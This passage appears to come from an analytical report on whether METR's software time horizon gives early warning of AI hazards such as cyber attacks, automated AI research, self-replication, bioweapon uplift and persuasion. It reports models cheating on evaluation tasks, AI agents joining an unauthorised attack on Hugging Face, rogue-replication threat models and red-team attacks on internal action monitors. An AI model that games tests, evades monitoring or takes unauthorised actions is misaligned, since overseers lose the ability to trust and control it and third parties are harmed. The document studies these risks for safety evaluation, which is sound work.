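| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 14 months |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
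| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 2 months |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | none |

All but the last alarm would have come before the attack. But the 8-hour alarm would have left little time to act, because Carlini and colleagues had already studied Mythos Preview for about a month when they announced it. METR added the 16-hour figure to its chart only in May, after the attack. The table also relies on hindsight, because nobody in early 2025 had shown that warning of a complete attack on this range required a one-hour alarm rather than a ten-hour one.

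Cyber tests of moderate difficulty would have given about as much warning as the software horizon. No model could complete AISI's expert-level security exercises before April 2025. An alarm set for the first success would have sounded 12 months before the first complete network attack, almost as early as the one-hour alarm. Models had started succeeding at easier exercises earlier. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a British government announcement, puts success on apprentice-level exercises at under 9% in 2023 and around 50% in 2025. Irregular is a firm that tests models' offensive abilities, and its *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports a similarly steady rise over 18 months on its private easy and medium tasks.

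The software horizon predicted the date of reliable success more accurately than the cyber horizon. If we treat the range as a 20-hour task, we can extend each trend from February 2026 to the month when models should finish it half the time. METR's software horizon of 12 hours, doubling every 4.2 months, reaches 20 hours in May 2026. Lyptus's cyber horizon of 3.2 hours, doubling every 5.7 months, reaches 20 hours in May 2027. In results that AISI published in May 2026, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the range in six of ten attempts, so the software trend was right to the month and the cyber trend was a year late.

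This success could easily be luck, because it is one well-timed prediction from several possible starting points. If the calculation starts from the 10.5 hours that Lyptus measured with a larger token budget, the cyber trend gives July 2026, which is nearly as accurate. Most of the error therefore came from comparing a score measured with two million tokens to a range that allowed 100 million. The 20 hours is also an estimate, and LLM Wiki's *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a secondary summary of AISI's work in March, puts the same attack at about 14 hours.

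### Whether long-task skill adds anything

A general score would be useful alongside cyber tests if it explained why models with equal security skill perform differently in a long attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* provides some evidence of such differences by comparing two open-weight models with earlier closed models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short security exercises, but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones, a cyber range. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the exercises but fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the range.

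Both models did worse in the long attack than their short-task scores would suggest. A lack of long-task skill would explain this, and METR's horizon for Opus 4.5 is less than half that for Opus 4.6. But AISI cautions that one can't tell from a stalled run whether the model lacked the security skill for a particular step or the ability to carry out a long plan. AISI also has few ranges, and it made no special effort to bring out the open-weight models' full ability. Measuring the software horizons of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro would help show whether long-task skill was the problem. If their horizons were much shorter than those of closed models with equal security skill, the general score would have predicted the shortfall on the range.

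### From Mythos Preview to GPT-6 Astra

The Last Ones soon became too easy to measure further gains. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 finished the range in two of ten attempts in AISI's first tests. It later finished in three of ten. The newer version of Mythos Preview also completed AISI's second range, an attack on a simulated industrial control system, in three of ten attempts. The original version had completed none, so checking the alarm only when a company announces a new model can miss a substantial gain. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that by July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 nearly completed The Last Ones on average.

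OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes the model as OpenAI's first with "Critical" cyber ability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares it with GPT-5.6 Sol on three sets of tests. The first uses current software and devices with no planted flaws, the second uses attacks in several stages, and the third consists of short tasks.

| Irregular's tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
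|---|---|---|
| Real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real systems, medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real systems, hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real systems, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Attacks in several stages | 27% | 59% |
| Short tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short tasks: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The success rate on multi-stage attacks more than doubled, while scores on the short vulnerability tasks were already too high to rise much. It is unclear whether the software time horizon rose first this time, because GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left METR (2026) without a firm value for the model's horizon from which to measure a rise.

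The most interesting result for an early warning is that Astra was no better than Sol at avoiding detection, though it was much better at nearly everything else. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as observing that attacks by current models tend to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. If stealth is the limiting skill for attacks on well-watched networks, the software horizon could keep rising for a long time while the danger of those attacks stayed the same, and then fail to show when models became stealthy enough. METR's tasks include little that would measure stealth, because an agent repairing a program doesn't need to avoid detection.

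AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no planted route to the goal. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes it as a simulated research company whose network has separate zones, protected administrator accounts and automatic threat detection. The models received an objective and no further guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run. GPT-6 Astra solved every run it completed, at a median cost of $429, and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra did the same at a median cost of $168.

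As with the exploit result, the score jumped from zero to the maximum between one model and the next. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI took five months to build the range, and that models solved it the first time AISI used it. At a doubling time of 4.2 to 4.7 months, horizons more than double in five months, so a test that is just too hard for the best models when work on it begins may be solvable by the time it is finished.

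The software alarms came well before this event. The 1-hour, 4-hour and 8-hour levels would have given 19, 10 and 7 months of warning, counting to Astra's release in September. But the defended network in the test was easier to attack than many real ones. No human team monitored it, one standard Windows protection was off, and a faulty router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI had also disabled the models' safeguards. On the other hand, AISI expects that better scaffolding or a larger budget could improve the results, and it did not test how much the models could help a skilled human attacker.

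People who defend ordinary networks may get their most useful warning from closed models. The National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027, since they trail the frontier by four to six months. In one check on that lag, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones about three months after Mythos Preview did, somewhat less than the usual lag. This was five months after the software horizon passed 8 hours.

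## Checking the warning for automated AI research and self-replication

METR's software tasks measure many of the skills needed to break into a network, but they are more directly related to the hazard of automated AI research because some of them are AI research. METR's suite includes a set of AI research problems called RE-Bench, and METR lists AI research among the subjects of HCAST, its larger set of software tasks. The connection to self-replication is almost as direct, since METR designed its first agent tasks to test for it.

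A general score should therefore track automated AI research and self-replication better than it tracks any other hazard. But because the score and these hazards involve the same work, they rise together. The only warning comes from setting the alarm below the time horizon that the harm requires, and someone has to estimate that horizon. METR came close to doing so in November 2025.

### From a time horizon to a finding of low risk

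METR spent two weeks that month evaluating GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It asked whether this model, or any that OpenAI might develop in the next six months, could bring about either of two things that might lead to an AI takeover. One was AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or that sets off an explosion in capabilities some other way. The other was "rogue replication", in which AI systems get and keep the resources they need to run and evade shutdown.

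METR first measured the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 minutes to nearly six hours. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes on the same tasks (3.6 hours on the later, enlarged suite), so the new model was on trend. METR then looked for reasons the figure might be too low. Reviewers had confirmed cheating in 14 runs and found seven faulty tasks. Counting the cheating as success and dropping the faulty tasks would have raised the horizon to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still thought far from concerning. OpenAI's own scaffold seemed to perform worse than METR's.

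To project the trend forward, METR resampled its data many times to get a range of plausible growth rates for OpenAI's models and plausible starting values for this model. It also assumed that OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use 60 days before the release. For each future date, METR took the value that only 2.5% of the projections exceeded, which for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. This was cautious, since a horizon of 2.7 hours that doubles every four months would reach about nine hours in seven months, which covers the five months to April and the 60-day head start. METR expected most other ways of projecting the trend to stay below 20 hours, and adopted that as its upper bound.

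The last step was to connect time horizons with harm. A model with a horizon below 20 hours would probably fail more than half the time at software projects that take an expert over 20 hours. Its 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long, so it would often fail at day-long tasks too. METR added that agents usually do worse in messy real work than on its tasks. Agents that could solve hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine. In early 2025, when horizons were about an hour, METR had found little or no productivity gain for experienced open-source developers who used AI.

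For research, METR also pointed to a bottleneck. Reading, correcting and understanding AI-written code in detail probably takes more than a tenth of the time that writing it would have taken, at least in some areas. A person who has to do that can't become ten times faster, however fast the AI is. If AI takes over a share s of the work and does it k times as fast, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

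Even if AI did its share s of the work instantly, the speed-up would be only 1/(1 − s), so a tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. METR doubted that models with such a horizon would be reliable enough for that. Rogue replication seemed even less likely, because fraud investigators and police would be working against the agents. METR concluded that the risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents was very low for the next six months.

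### What the argument assumes

METR judged that either harm requires more than 20 hours but didn't say how much more, so the size of the safety margin is unknown. At the recent pace of one doubling every four months, the margin would be four months if the true requirement were 40 hours and a year if it were 160 hours.

The projection also assumed that no algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power would break the trend. METR noted that it had been making such forecasts for only about eight months. It accepted several statements from OpenAI without verifying them, including that the company knew of no technique, beyond those it had shared, that would drastically improve the results. METR also acknowledged that agents could take over without either of its two precursors, by sabotaging the work of AI developers who rely on them.

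The argument could not be reused for long, because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the leading models' horizons. To estimate the longest horizon its suite could measure, METR constructed an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent on each task. Its horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. By May 2026, METR's interval for Claude Mythos Preview was 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes the 20-hour bound. Mythos Preview is an Anthropic model, so this doesn't contradict a projection about OpenAI's models. But an evaluator could no longer have used the same tasks to show that a leading model's horizon was below 20 hours.

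### Research speed inside Anthropic

A more direct way to check for automated research is to ask whether an AI company is making faster progress and, if so, why. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its findings on 5 November. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the review at length, Anthropic gave them access to, among other things, scores for unreleased models, data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and spending on agents, and about 15 interviews with key staff.

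METR concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were close to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

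Three of the models behind that estimate were unreleased, and Anthropic had finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, was 1.7. METR says its figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anyone who tracks only released models therefore sees the change late, a delay that METR's 60-day allowance was meant to cover.

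METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. Taken literally, that means Anthropic gained an extra year of progress in twelve months, with about 0.8 of that year coming from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* notes that the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, but METR thought other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

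Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the figure. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing what drives the speed-up would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research, but said it was hard to tell by how much.

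The philosopher Toby Ord interprets the public evidence differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually produce a one-time jump. If the trend line allows for that jump, 80,000 Hours reports, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic left unredacted. That is a fair account of METR's reasoning, but readers have to trust evidence they can't see. Ord's figure falls within METR's range, and people outside the company have little basis for narrowing it.

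In informal polls, employees with access to the best internal model gave much larger numbers, saying on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and personal productivity is different from the company's pace. By the formula for overall speed-up, a twelvefold gain on 55% of the work would only double the speed of the work as a whole.

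In a July note, METR (2026) tried to infer researchers' productivity from the amount of code Anthropic was producing. Assuming that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, METR estimated a productivity gain of between 2.3 and 2.7 times. But it listed several reasons the volume of code could be misleading. For example, AI may write twice as many lines for the same function, and researchers may be producing code because it is fun.

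Anthropic's own September figures rate its AI research on a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work at AL4 rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Claude had not reached AL5 in any area. Anthropic also acknowledges a problem with using AI to evaluate work that AI has done.

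The jump to 26% probably happened for the same reason as the similar jump in exploit writing, because the measure counts only tasks that Claude can nearly complete. The share of work that Claude led grew more than 25-fold in six months, while a horizon that doubles every four months would grow 2.8-fold in that time. In February, someone watching only this share would have seen almost nothing, even though METR's horizon had grown from one hour to 12 hours in the previous year.

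### How much notice the horizon gave

The lead time depends on which event the warning was supposed to precede. Anthropic's index began to rise faster in October 2025. METR estimates a doubled pace, caused mainly by AI, for October 2026. The table gives the lead time before each event, using the same alarm levels as for cyber attacks.

| Alarm level on METR's software horizon | First model to reach it | Lead before October 2025 | Lead before October 2026 |
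|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 8 months | 20 months |
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | −1 month | 11 months |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | −4 months | 8 months |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | −6 months | 6 months |

The later date suits automated research better, since METR attributes much of the early acceleration to other causes. All four alarms would have come at least half a year before that date. But the one-hour alarm would have been hard to defend in the meantime, because a sceptic could have cited METR's study of open-source developers as proof that the alarm was false.

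The horizon's growth rate was a much poorer guide than its level. The horizon grows exponentially when a capability index rises linearly, so an index that rises 1.9 times as fast should cut a four-month doubling time to about two months. METR's values for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 imply a doubling in about two and a half months, but both uncertainty intervals are so wide that this could easily be chance. After that, the suite was too easy to show whether the doubling time had shortened, and second-hand figures for longer tasks suggest it was about four months again.

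The acceleration may have been partly specific to Anthropic. 80,000 Hours says that Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models. METR's possible explanations are that Anthropic was catching up or that it had tuned its models less to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but was convinced by it. Both the index and the horizon favour tasks that are easy to grade, so neither can show whether research that is harder to judge has sped up as much. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own finding that progress has been faster since 2024.

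### Who was surprised

People who followed the horizon had good reason to expect agents that could do long research tasks. Those agents arrived, but many of these people failed to predict how they would affect the pace of research. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong and calls the review a big update towards superintelligence within one to two years.

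There was no way to convert one quantity into the other. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) had found significant disagreement over what measurements of AI research ability imply. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* estimated that making all of a company's research labour four times as fast would make AI progress 1.75 times as fast, and considered it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were doing this.

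Redwood's estimate also helps in comparing METR's two evaluations. The first was about researchers becoming ten times as fast, and the second found progress about twice as fast. If progress grows as a fixed power of labour speed, and Redwood's pair of numbers is right, doubling the speed of progress requires labour to be about 5.6 times as fast, and labour ten times as fast makes progress about 2.5 times as fast, which is within METR's range for Anthropic. The calculation extrapolates from a single guess and leaves out the part of the acceleration that AI didn't cause, so it can't show that anyone has reached the tenfold level. It does suggest that the level is closer than a comparison of ten with two implies.

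Other observers were not surprised. Thezvi made only minor changes to his expectations, because the companies had been reporting much the same thing. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, used business figures to raise the possibility of an acceleration. Frontier companies' combined revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Revenue has little to do with autonomy, but the figures were available to everyone and, unlike task-based tests, were not limited by a shortage of hard tasks.

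Anthropic's hazard tests were less helpful. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says the company's August risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before because models had saturated its best task-based tests. According to Scripps News, METR thinks the public version of Anthropic's report understated the acceleration. Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market launch that it has crossed its own threshold for research speed, which is two years of progress in one year.

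### What agents achieve alone

METR's expenditure horizon (METR, 2026) gives a far less dramatic picture. It is the budget at which people become more cost-effective than an AI agent at improving something. Small budgets favour the agent, which finds easy improvements cheaply and then slows down, while people keep making progress. The measure includes the dollar cost of experiments, labour and running the model.

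The first trial used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had a model estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent that reached a 1.2% improvement for $1,000 and then made no more progress would have an expenditure horizon of $3,000, since people would need to spend that much to match it.

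The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the real results ranged from $0 to $3,300. METR gave the agents up to $10,000 a run and started them from a version that people had already optimised heavily. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when checked. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that most were changes to settings. Agents had done somewhat better in the contest itself, where METR (2026) counted four recent records credited to them by April.

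Agents contributed little alone in METR's trial, yet they have doubled a company's pace. The main reason for the difference is that the trial excluded people, but METR also did not test the newest models, and the easy gains in this contest were gone. METR's review found that AI speeds up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting researchers. One researcher said people find promising directions because they can "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Here, as when a skilled intruder takes advice from a model, a person supplies the judgement, so AI becomes effective as an assistant before it does alone.

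Under the speed-up formula, progress doubles if AI takes over two-thirds of the work and does it four times as fast, whereas a tenfold gain requires AI to take over at least 90% of the work. METR's 2025 argument dealt with the tenfold case. Even if it is right, AI-assisted research could speed up well before AI can deliver a tenfold gain. To get warning of this earlier speed-up, evaluators need to measure people working with models. METR has proposed a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work with and without AI, but considers it hard to organise.

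### Self-replication

Self-replication has not happened yet, so nobody can calculate a lead time. The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute's tests of the component skills, where success rose from under 5% to over 60% between early 2023 and summer 2025. METR's time horizon rose from about four minutes to 3.6 hours over roughly the same period, and it was more informative while success on the component tests was still near zero.

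The component tests have since become the better guide, but they don't show how close models are to the whole capability. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each of four successive stages would complete all four only 13% of the time, and even that assumes the average applies to every stage. A model could average 60% by being excellent at renting servers and installing software while always failing an identity check, and it then couldn't complete the route until it learned to pass that check.

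The institute said in its December 2025 report that self-replication attempts were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions. A real cloud provider, unlike a simplified one, can close an account as soon as it notices unusual activity. METR based its reasoning about rogue replication on the same difficulty. The limiting skill may therefore be staying undetected, as it may be for attacks on closely monitored networks.

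### Ability, propensity and containment

A time horizon doesn't measure agents' propensity to take unauthorised actions, or whether the barriers around them will hold, and better capability tests would not remove this limit. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 exposed it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company already knew they were skilled at cyber attacks, because it was testing them for that. After an investigation, METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. In its July post on investigating such incidents, METR treats agents' propensities as a separate subject, with its own questions and its own need for access to company data.

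METR argued that the models in its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max evaluation would be unable to cause the harm whatever their inclinations, so its argument did not depend on propensity. METR said it had not assessed the model's alignment. It did run 30 trials of scenarios in which a model can resort to blackmail, leak secrets or let someone die, and the model never took the harmful action. But a model that takes such an action 1% of the time has about a three in four chance of completing 30 trials without doing so, and at that rate about a dozen of 1,200 agents would take it.

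As models become more capable, more of the safety case has to rest on monitoring. Business Today reports that in August about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, and that a monitor checked each action before the agents carried it out. The monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000 in the month. Those figures don't show how many actions the monitor wrongly let through. METR staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring in the spring, and a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee did the same at OpenAI in the autumn. Both teams found previously unknown vulnerabilities.

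## Finding the hazards that a general score misses

Automated research and self-replication resemble the work in METR's tasks, but other harms look nothing like it. Besides advice on engineered pandemics, METR's 2024 protocol lists several dangers from models that can't do substantial work on a computer by themselves. Superhuman skill in a narrow field of science could lead to new weapons, and convincing deepfakes could make it hard to know what is true. METR also named slower social harms, such as moral stagnation, and said there were many others. It wrote that its protocol "would not catch them" and asked for separate evaluations.

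### Searching for routes that need little autonomy

An evaluator can extend METR's list by taking a route to harm that requires a model to work alone for a long time and asking what could replace that work. A capable person might do that part, as the skilled intruder did in the invented network attack. The model might also cause the harm in a single conversation or through many short jobs.

| Route | Who does the long work | What to measure |
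|---|---|---|
| Advice | A capable person | What people achieve with and without the model |
| Narrow scientific model | A scientist with a laboratory | Whether the model's designs work |
| Conversation | Nobody, since it takes minutes | Changes in people's views or actions |
| Mass production of content | Nobody, since each item is short | Cost per item and number of people reached |

To find hazards that a general score misses, we can imagine that time horizons had stopped growing in February 2025, at about one hour, and ask which harms could still have become more likely. Those harms need their own tests.

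The evaluator can also look for models that score low on general skill and high on a hazard test. Even a strong correlation across dozens of models doesn't rule out such exceptions, and one clear exception shows that a model can do well on the hazard test without the general skill.

### Biological knowledge and task length

The dates are clearest in biology. The AI Security Institute wrote its biology questions to be hard, and people with PhDs or equivalent experience score 38% on them. Models scored about 40% below that baseline in 2022 and passed it at the start of 2024. By 2025, the best models scored up to 60% above it, or a score of about 61%.

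In the institute's troubleshooting questions, the test-taker reads about an experiment that has gone wrong and suggests a fix. Models first beat the experts on these in mid-2024, and the best now score a little over 80%, compared with the experts' 44%. Some later questions include photographs like those a novice might take when asking for help, and models overtook experts on those questions in mid-2025.

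When models first beat biology PhD holders, METR's software horizon was about four to six minutes. The table shows roughly how many months of warning two of the alarm levels used for cyber attacks would have given before each biology milestone. A negative number means the alarm would have come after the milestone.

| Milestone in the institute's tests | Date | Lead of the 1-hour alarm | Lead of the 8-hour alarm |
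|---|---|---|---|
| Beating experts on open-ended questions | Early 2024 | −13 months | −25 months |
| Beating experts at troubleshooting | Mid-2024 | −8 months | −20 months |
| Writing feasible laboratory protocols | Late 2024 | −3 months | −15 months |
| Beating experts at troubleshooting from photographs | Mid-2025 | 4 months | −8 months |

Scores on knowledge tests of this kind can therefore rise a long way while agentic skill stays low. Only the one-hour alarm would have come before the last of these milestones, and no alarm would have come before the earlier ones.

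The tests have since lost much of their value as a warning, because nearly every new model beats the experts. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that a model built for programming roughly matched human experts on two tests of practical knowledge about viruses and other pathogens, though it did no better than other open models. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), all 13 models scored between 48% and 61% on the pathogen test, compared with 31% for experts. The top five were within one percentage point. The test has only 100 questions, which gives a sampling error of about five points, so it can't show which of the five is best.

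A high score also doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge a user could apply. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* compares results on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 troubleshooting questions from the non-profit SecureBio. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, and novices with AI scored 28%. Recent models scored between 55% and 61% on their own. The gap between novices with AI and models alone may partly reflect newer models, but it suggests that novices didn't benefit from much of the models' knowledge, perhaps because they asked the wrong questions or rejected correct answers.

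### What novices achieved in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether such help makes a difference in physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that stand in for parts of producing a virus. A statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques, and the staff who assessed their samples didn't know which group had produced them.

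The preregistered main outcome was completion of a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed it.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to show that AI gave no help. The researchers had planned for about 14 successes without AI and 31 with it. At the completion rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

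A later, more sensitive analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, though the data also fit a slight handicap or more than a doubling of the chance of success. The AI group did get further before failing, with a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

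AI appears to help much more on computer-based tasks. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study in which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. This ratio and the laboratory ratio measure different things, but even the top of the laboratory interval is well below 4.16. So although a time horizon can understate a model's knowledge, a hazard test can also mislead by overstating real uplift.

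Hong and colleagues suggest that experts write benchmark questions in precise terms and can recognise a bad answer, while novices often can't do either. In the trial, participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by copying than by reading. During the trial, those with AI lost some confidence in it, while those without it became more confident that it would have helped them.

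### Whether the laboratory result will last

The trial is more reassuring if the novices failed because they lacked manual skill and practised judgement, often called tacit knowledge, since better models might not help much with that. It is less reassuring if they failed because the models gave them bad advice, which the next release could fix.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, favour the second explanation, at least in part. They analysed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, had similarly told the press that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

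*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak defence. Both analyses come from SecureBio, which also wrote the virology test, and neither measures what novices can do with the newer models. But if bad advice was the obstacle in 2025, an evaluator shouldn't assume that the 2025 result still holds.

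Evidence on whether heavier use of AI helps is also mixed. The AI Security Institute reports that in its internal studies, novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such link on the one task where they could check. The link the institute found could arise even if the advice helped little, because people whose experiments are going well have more reason to keep asking questions.

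The trial also tested only novices. The review suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more, since they can ask sharper questions and judge the answers. They also have fewer missing skills for AI to supply. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices.

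Whether the general indicator came late in biology therefore depends on which event counts. The one-hour alarm came more than a year after a model beat experts on questions. But by August 2025, six months after the alarm, the trial had found no clear sign of a large rise in the number of novices who could complete the laboratory work. The alarm could still prove early for such a rise, but only by coincidence, because METR's software tasks don't measure whether a person can follow advice in a laboratory.

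### Biological design models

Some models that cannot hold a conversation can still contribute to a biological hazard. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* distinguishes general-purpose language models from biological design tools, which researchers train on molecules or genes. A genome language model, for example, learns from genetic sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. It generates continuations from the beginning of a sequence, and scientists choose which ones to build and test.

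These models have no agentic score. METR's tasks provide written instructions and a computer to operate, and a genome model can't use either. In a spreadsheet, its time horizon should be blank, because a zero would wrongly suggest that someone had measured its ability and found none.

Other general warnings, such as rules based on training compute, could also miss a fairly small model trained on detailed genetic or structural data, even though such a model can do work that much larger chatbots can't.

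In the best-known demonstration, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used two genome models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs killed the bacteria they were meant to infect. The researchers released the result as a preprint in September 2025, and *Science* published it in the summer of 2026.

How much the model contributed is in dispute. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) compares the work to training a language model on 15,000 poems, including 134 copies of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, and then prompting it with that poem's opening lines. If the output is a poem about a sailor and an albatross, it is mostly evidence that the model learned the original. On this view, the model produced a variation on a virus it had effectively memorised, which is much easier than inventing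 one to order.

The objection lowers the estimate of what these models can do today, but a general score still wouldn't measure it. An evaluator would have to find out how far a working design can depart from known examples, which a software time horizon doesn't show. Although unimpressed, eukaryote would like the research to stop while it is still at this stage.

Such models are difficult to evaluate because, while a program can check whether software runs, someone has to build a biological design to learn whether it works. Building the most dangerous designs would be unacceptable, so evaluators have to rely on harmless substitutes and on judging how much expertise the user needs. At present the user needs a lot, so building a dangerous design would take trained scientists with laboratories. Pappas reports in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?* that the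 research is moving faster than the rules for it. The United Kingdom has since set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and Google DeepMind plans to give trusted users access to its specialised science models through its work with the lab.

### Persuasion in a quarter of an hour

A conversation can change someone's mind without either side doing anything METR would call a long task. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each person rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI model or a human persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They weren't told whether they were talking to an AI or a human. A control group instead chatted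 with a model about a non-political topic.

The AI models moved opinions further than every group of people they faced. They beat randomly chosen members of the public by 8.2 percentage points, the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6, elite competitive debaters by 4.6 and professional canvassers by 5.9. The debaters lost even though they chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

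In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

The time horizon can't measure this advantage, partly because it doesn't account for how fast the model works. In persuasion, the AI's whole advantage came from speed. The models wrote replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. Without the limit, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 under it. The number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

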